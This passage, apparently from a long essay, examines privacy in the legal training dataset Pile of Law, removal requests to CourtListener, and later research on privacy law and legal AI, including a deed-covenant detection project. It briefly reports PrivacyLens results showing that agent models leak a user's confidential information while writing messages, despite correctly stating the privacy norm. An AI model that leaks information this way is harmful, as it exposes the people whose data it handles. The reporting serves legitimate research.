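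Courts publish Berger's conviction so that the public can check how judges reason. If a model learns about the conviction and repeats it to a landlord who types in Berger's name, both the recipient and the purpose have changed. The US Supreme Court recognized a similar concern in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), when it allowed the FBI to withhold a man's compiled criminal record even though the separate entries might be public documents in courthouses. The Court reasoned that scattered records are hard to find and that compiling them affects privacy. A developer who based a minimum standard on that decision would be stricter than one who based it on Rule 5.2, so developers who choose a country's law must still choose a standard within it.

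A closer parallel comes from Canada, where a website run from Romania copied judgments from a free legal database that blocks search engines, and let search engines index the copies. In 2017 the Federal Court ruled that the site had broken Canadian privacy law. The judgments were already public, but the site made it easier for an employer or a neighbor to find them by searching for a person's name.

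Contextual integrity raises a different problem for text from outside the courts. American courts presume openness because they exercise public power, and that reason doesn't apply to publishing a stranger's post in a cancer support group. The law still makes sense as a minimum standard for what to remove, but the fact that a court would have printed a detail is not a reason to keep it. A filter trained on courts' decisions to print or withhold details could easily make that mistake, because it treats the names that courts printed as examples of what to keep.

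Removing a name also does not always hide the person. Subramani and colleagues cite a finding by the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney that gender, full birth date and postal code are enough to identify 87% of people in the United States. Rule 5.2 helps because a year of birth identifies people much less precisely than a full date. But a local newspaper from 1989 may have named the burglar in the German version of Berger's sentence, and a model trained on both the newspaper and the judgment could have enough information to connect them. A filter that handles one document at a time would miss the connection, and a court deciding what to withhold in a single case cannot foresee everything else a model will be trained on.

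### Notice, consent and a request for removal

Most people in court records did not agree to appear in them. Defendants have no choice, and neither do many witnesses and victims. For their dataset, Henderson and colleagues relied on how the agencies had already weighed privacy against transparency, rather than on consent. They also relied on removal requests for cases where the result was harmful.

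Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, makes a stronger argument about notice. Its board's 2018 statement, *Responding to GDPR "Right to Erasure" Requests*, points out that litigants who want privacy can ask the court to seal documents or let them use a pseudonym, as "Jane Roe" did in *Roe v. Wade*. The board thinks those who fail to ask should not expect a website to protect them afterwards. This is reasonable for a party with a lawyer who knew that the judgment would be public. It is less convincing for a witness, or for someone who lost a case in 1985 and could hardly have known that a company would train a model on it. Subramani and colleagues prefer that datasets let people opt in. For court records this would be a serious drawback, since anyone with something embarrassing in a judgment could keep it out.

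People who object later can request removal. Suppose Berger finds his sentence in Pile of Law. The instructions on Hugging Face tell him to send a takedown request to the original source and to notify the dataset's authors in the page's community section, after which they will remove the content. That section is a public forum, so he would have to draw attention to the record he wants people to forget.

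If the judgment came from CourtListener, Berger would send his request to Free Law Project. Under its *CourtListener.com Content Removal Policy*, last modified in July 2026, the organization will generally block search engines from indexing the page on request, but it will not delete a public document without a court order. If Berger obtained an order for redaction, Free Law Project would generally replace his name with initials or a black box and add a note explaining the change.

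Invoking European law would probably not help him either. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. In 2018 CourtListener's domain registrar passed on such a request, and Free Law Project announced that it would not comply. It argued that the GDPR did not apply to it because it is an American organization with no activities in Europe. It also argued that even if the GDPR did apply, the law has exceptions for free expression, archives in the public interest and legal claims. This is the organization's legal position, not a court's ruling.

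Under Free Law Project's compromise, people who search for Berger's name on a general search engine are unlikely to find the judgment, but people doing legal research on CourtListener still can. Training a model on the judgment can undo the compromise, because the model may repeat the judgment's contents to anyone who asks. Pile of Law preserved half of the compromise by asking users to keep search engines away from the data, but blocking search engines does not stop a model from memorizing a name.

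It is also unclear whether the authors would remove the sentence if CourtListener refused to. Their instructions mention the request to the source and the notice to them, but do not state that the source must agree. If it must, Berger needs a court order. If a notice is enough, the dataset offers him more protection than the archive it was copied from. Either way, the deletion would not affect the copy in *MultiLegalPile*.

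Dataset builders could make better use of the blocks that CourtListener already applies. Free Law Project marks each blocked page with a tag that web crawlers can read. The tag shows that somebody objected to being easy to find, which is close to the information a privacy filter needs. A developer who copied pages from the site could leave out the tagged ones, or at least replace the names in them, without waiting for a court order.

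## Later experiments and the authors' own follow-up work

Developers can also bring privacy law into a language model without filtering its training data, by teaching the model the law or testing whether its decisions comply. Three projects from 2024 and 2025 did this, apparently independently of *Pile of Law*, which none of them cites. All three describe each disclosure using terms from contextual integrity, such as the sender, the recipient and the conditions of sharing.

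The authors of *Pile of Law* meanwhile moved on to copyright, legal reasoning and a search for racist clauses in California property records.

### Teaching models health privacy law

The health privacy law HIPAA has hundreds of detailed provisions, but few public court cases apply them, so Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent cases for *GOLDCOIN*. They split HIPAA's Privacy Rule into 691 provisions, and GPT-4 picked out 269 that permit a disclosure and 40 that forbid one. For each of these, GPT-4 wrote a short story in which somebody passes on medical information. Automatic checks discarded stories that lacked a sender, a recipient or another required detail, or that no longer matched the provision. The team kept one story per provision, 309 in all.

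It then trained four small open models on the stories and tested them on real U.S. court cases. The harder test used 107 cases to which HIPAA applied, and the model had to decide whether the law permitted the disclosure.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After training on the text of HIPAA | After training on the invented cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 46.7% | 39.3% | 69.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.1% | 43.0% | 79.4% |
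| Mistral 7B | 50.5% | 53.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.4% | 68.2% | 76.6% |

The models learned far more from cases than from the statute. This fits the idea behind Pile of Law's learned filter, that a model can pick up a legal standard from individual decisions. However, the comparison is a little unfair because the models trained on the statute were trained only to recite its provisions, which is poor preparation for judging a dispute.

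The accuracy figures also look better than they are. HIPAA permitted the disclosure in 80 of the 107 cases, so a program that always answered "permitted" would score 74.8%. Mistral 7B did best on a measure that weights permitted and forbidden cases equally, and its published scores imply that it caught 13 of the 27 forbidden disclosures and wrongly flagged 12 of the 80 permitted ones. A filter with that record would miss more than half of the violations. The models also often failed to identify the right legal basis for their verdicts. Llama 2 13B, the best of the four at naming the relevant provision, did so in only 53% of cases.

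In an easier test, the models had to distinguish the HIPAA cases from 107 other privacy cases. Llama 2 13B got 99.5% right, but it had scored 91% before any training, probably because most of the cases can be sorted by whether the setting is medical.

A developer could not simply run such a model over a web crawl. HIPAA binds mainly health care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them. It forbids a nurse from posting a patient's diagnosis online but doesn't apply to a neighbor who posts the same diagnosis, although the patient is just as exposed. Whether HIPAA forbids a post depends on who wrote it and whether the patient agreed, and a crawled page often doesn't reveal either.

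### Court cases and company policies as test material

Two of the same researchers helped extend the approach to European law. In *PrivaCI-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected about 6,400 examples and asked models whether the relevant law permitted, prohibited or did not apply to each one. The examples include GoldCoin's court cases, 2,462 GDPR violations, 675 permitted examples based on company privacy policies and 70 cases from the American Civil Liberties Union. For the EU's AI Act, which had no case law yet, they used GPT-4o to write 3,000 scenarios from the possible answers to a compliance questionnaire.

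The best scores with ordinary prompting were 92% on the GDPR (GPT-4o-mini), 89% on HIPAA (DeepSeek R1) and 78% on the AI Act (QwQ-32B). Instructions to plan step by step sometimes sharply reduced accuracy, with DeepSeek R1 falling from 91% to 48% on the GDPR. The models did better when the researchers supplied the applicable provisions and the key facts about sender, recipient and purpose. When the models had to search for the provisions themselves, irrelevant results could mislead them.

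The GDPR score is hard to interpret because every prohibited example is an enforcement case and the permitted ones come from company policies. A model could do well by recognizing the type of document, much as Pile of Law's model may have favored "Jane Doe" in anything that sounded like a court opinion. A privacy policy is also weak evidence that a company's conduct is legal, since the company is describing itself. One of the two policy collections dates from 2016, before the GDPR began to apply, although Li and colleagues kept only the policies from it that could be linked to GDPR provisions. A better test would pair complaints that regulators upheld with similar complaints they rejected.

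Later work has continued in this direction. In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about the GDPR, the AI Act and HIPAA using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *ContextLens* (2026) concerns legal compliance when the context is imperfect, as it usually is with web text. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) looks for privacy norms in a model's internal representations and tries to steer the model with them. All of this work targets a model's judgment or behavior, and a developer could apply it to a model pretrained on unfiltered data.

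### Stating a privacy rule and following it

A model that can state a privacy rule may still break it. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how often agents do this, where agents are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email and calendars. It used 493 situations in which sharing certain information would violate a norm. Some came from 15 U.S. laws, policies and professional codes, including HIPAA and the American Bar Association's confidentiality rule. Others came from research on vulnerable groups and from paid volunteers.

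The team turned each situation into a story and then into a simulated task. In one, John asks an agent to help him write to his manager, and the agent sees in his calendar that he is talking to other companies about a job. The team asked each model whether sharing the information would be acceptable and then had it write the message. They also instructed the models to protect privacy.

| Model | Correct answers about sharing | Leaks among messages that did the task well |
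|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 23.2% |

The smallest of these models gave the worst answers and leaked the least. The near-perfect scores in the middle column may overstate the models' understanding, because the correct answer to every question was "no", so a model that objected to all sharing would score 100% without understanding any norm. The leaks are more direct evidence, although these models date from 2023 and 2024 and current ones may behave differently.

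Filtering pretraining data would not have prevented these leaks, because the agent found John's plans in his calendar while it was working. The results are more relevant to O'Keefe's program of law-following AI, which concerns what an agent does.

### From privacy to copyright

Henderson and Jurafsky took up copyright the year after they released the dataset. In *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023), they and four other Stanford researchers examined how fair use, the U.S. doctrine that allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work, might apply to AI models. They cited *Pile of Law* for the view that privacy and toxicity filters need context, and left for future research whether a contextual approach could also help with copyright.

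However, they made a similar objection to existing tools. Most technical work on copyright is designed to detect nearly word-for-word copying. Such a filter can miss a translation or an abridgement, which is unlikely to be fair use, and block a parody, which may well be lawful.

Copyright is harder to handle by filtering training data, because courts consider how a text is used as well as the text itself. They weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was taken and the effect on its market. One company might train a model on novels to predict whether a passage is cheerful or sad, which is probably fair use. Another might train on the same novels and sell a model that reproduces them. Removing the novels would needlessly deprive the first company of useful data. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommended combining data filters with other measures, such as checking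 a model's output and tracing it back to the works that influenced it.

A learned filter for fair use would also lack the ready-made labels that made the immigration experiment possible. A fair use judgment settles a dispute about one use and rarely shows which passages of a book a model could safely reproduce.

Pile of Law proposed in 2022 that developers adopt standards that courts already had. The fair use paper instead proposed that law and technology develop together, and that lawmakers might grant some legal protection to companies that use strong safeguards. This protection would give companies a reason to build better filters, whereas the 2022 proposal relied on their goodwill.

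### Legal reasoning and interpretation

Other projects pursued the team's second goal from 2022, models that can reason about law. *LegalBench* (2023), a benchmark led by Neel Guha with Ho and Henderson among its authors, has 162 tasks, including some that test a model's understanding of privacy policies. A 2025 benchmark by Lucia Zheng and colleagues tests whether search tools can find the legal passages needed to answer bar exam and housing law questions. Neither benchmark covers filtering pretraining data.

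At Princeton, where Henderson now works, Luxi He, Henderson and others applied ideas from legal interpretation to the written principles that guide AI systems. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses the problem that two readers can apply the same principle differently. The researchers revised ambiguous principles, as an agency might revise a regulation, and gave models interpretive guidelines like those that judges use. Both methods made judgments more consistent. A developer could apply them to a written filtering policy, but the paper is about governing a model's behavior.

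### Finding racial covenants in property deeds

The follow-up project closest to the 2022 paper's ideas about offensive text took place in a county records office. Many U.S. property deeds contain racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying a home. The Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948 and Congress outlawed them in 1968, but they remain in the records. A 2021 California law, AB 1466, requires all 58 counties to find and redact them. A county lawyer must review each redaction, and the county must keep the unredacted original.

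*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford's RegLab helped Santa Clara County search its collection of more than 24 million deed documents. Henderson, Manning and Ho were coauthors. The team labeled 3,801 pages from Santa Clara and elsewhere, trained the open model Mistral 7B on about 80% of them, and used 739 of the rest to compare it with other methods.

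| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Keyword search allowing for misspellings | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 without examples | 99.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 with two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Mistral 7B trained on labeled deeds | 100% | 99.4% |

The trained model made new mistakes when the team ran it on the county's 5.2 million pages of older records. The Santa Clara pages in the test all dated from before the 1940s, but the full set included deeds from the 1960s and 1970s. In these, the model flagged "fair housing" clauses, which mention race to forbid discrimination. The toxicity filters had made a similar error with *Loving*. The team solved most of the problem by ignoring low-confidence results and any clause containing the words "fair housing". Afterwards, only two of 200 randomly chosen results were wrong. Web crawls have no similar phrase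 that a filter could use to distinguish slurs from discussions of them.

The number of covenants the model missed is harder to know. About 70% of the test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than 0.2% of the deeds in the full collection, and the team had found many of its examples by searching for racial terms. The recall of 99.4% may therefore not hold for covenants with unusual wording. Surani and colleagues suspect that the model missed a small number.

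Covenants are so rare in these deeds that even a low error rate creates a lot of work. The keyword search that allowed for misspellings wrongly flagged 2.2% of the test pages without a covenant. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 114,000 pages in the full collection, where the trained model found roughly 7,500 deeds with covenants. The search would probably make fewer errors in practice, because the labeled pages included deliberately difficult ones, but county lawyers would still have far more to read. The trained model needed six days and $258 of computing. The authors estimate that one person would have needed almost ten years and $1.4 million in wages.

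The team handled privacy more bluntly. Deeds recorded after 1980 can contain Social Security information, so it left those years out rather than train a model on them. It lost little by doing so, since the latest covenant it found was from 1974. A company building a general language model can't discard every source that might contain a Social Security number.

The project is good evidence that a model can learn a legal standard for offensive text well enough for practical use, which the 2022 paper had suggested but not attempted. It had unusual advantages, though, because the law specified a single type of clause and lawyers had already confirmed more than 4,500 of the model's findings. A developer cleaning a web crawl has to define many kinds of offensive text and usually deletes documents without anyone reading them. The developer could at least copy the rule about keeping originals, as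 Kandpal and colleagues did with the Common Pile.

### The experiment on web text

The *Pile of Law* team told Stanford HAI in 2022 that it hoped to try pseudonymizing asylum seekers' names across the internet, but no published attempt has been found. A search of one large preprint archive for learned pseudonymity filters applied to web text returned only *Pile of Law* and a 2023 survey. The search did not cover journals, news reports or company documents, so a study may exist elsewhere, and a company could run such a filter without announcing it.

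The task is much harder than the original experiment, in which the applicant in each immigration decision was already identified. A news article about an asylum case may name the applicant, a lawyer, a government minister and a smuggler, and the filter would have to determine which of them needs protection. It would also have to handle exiled dissidents who publish under their own names to draw attention to their cause. The training data contained only applicants before an immigration board, so it offers little help in recognizing people who want to be known.

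A convincing test would need web pages on which people had marked the names to remove. Researchers could then compare the learned filter with a simple one that removes every private person's name, and train a language model on each version of the text to see what it still revealed. The labeling looks feasible, since the covenant project needed fewer than 4,000 labeled pages and the annotators for *PrivacyLens* mostly agreed on which situations were sensitive (Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is complete agreement). However, those annotators had a short description of who was sharing what with whom, and many web pages would provide much less context.
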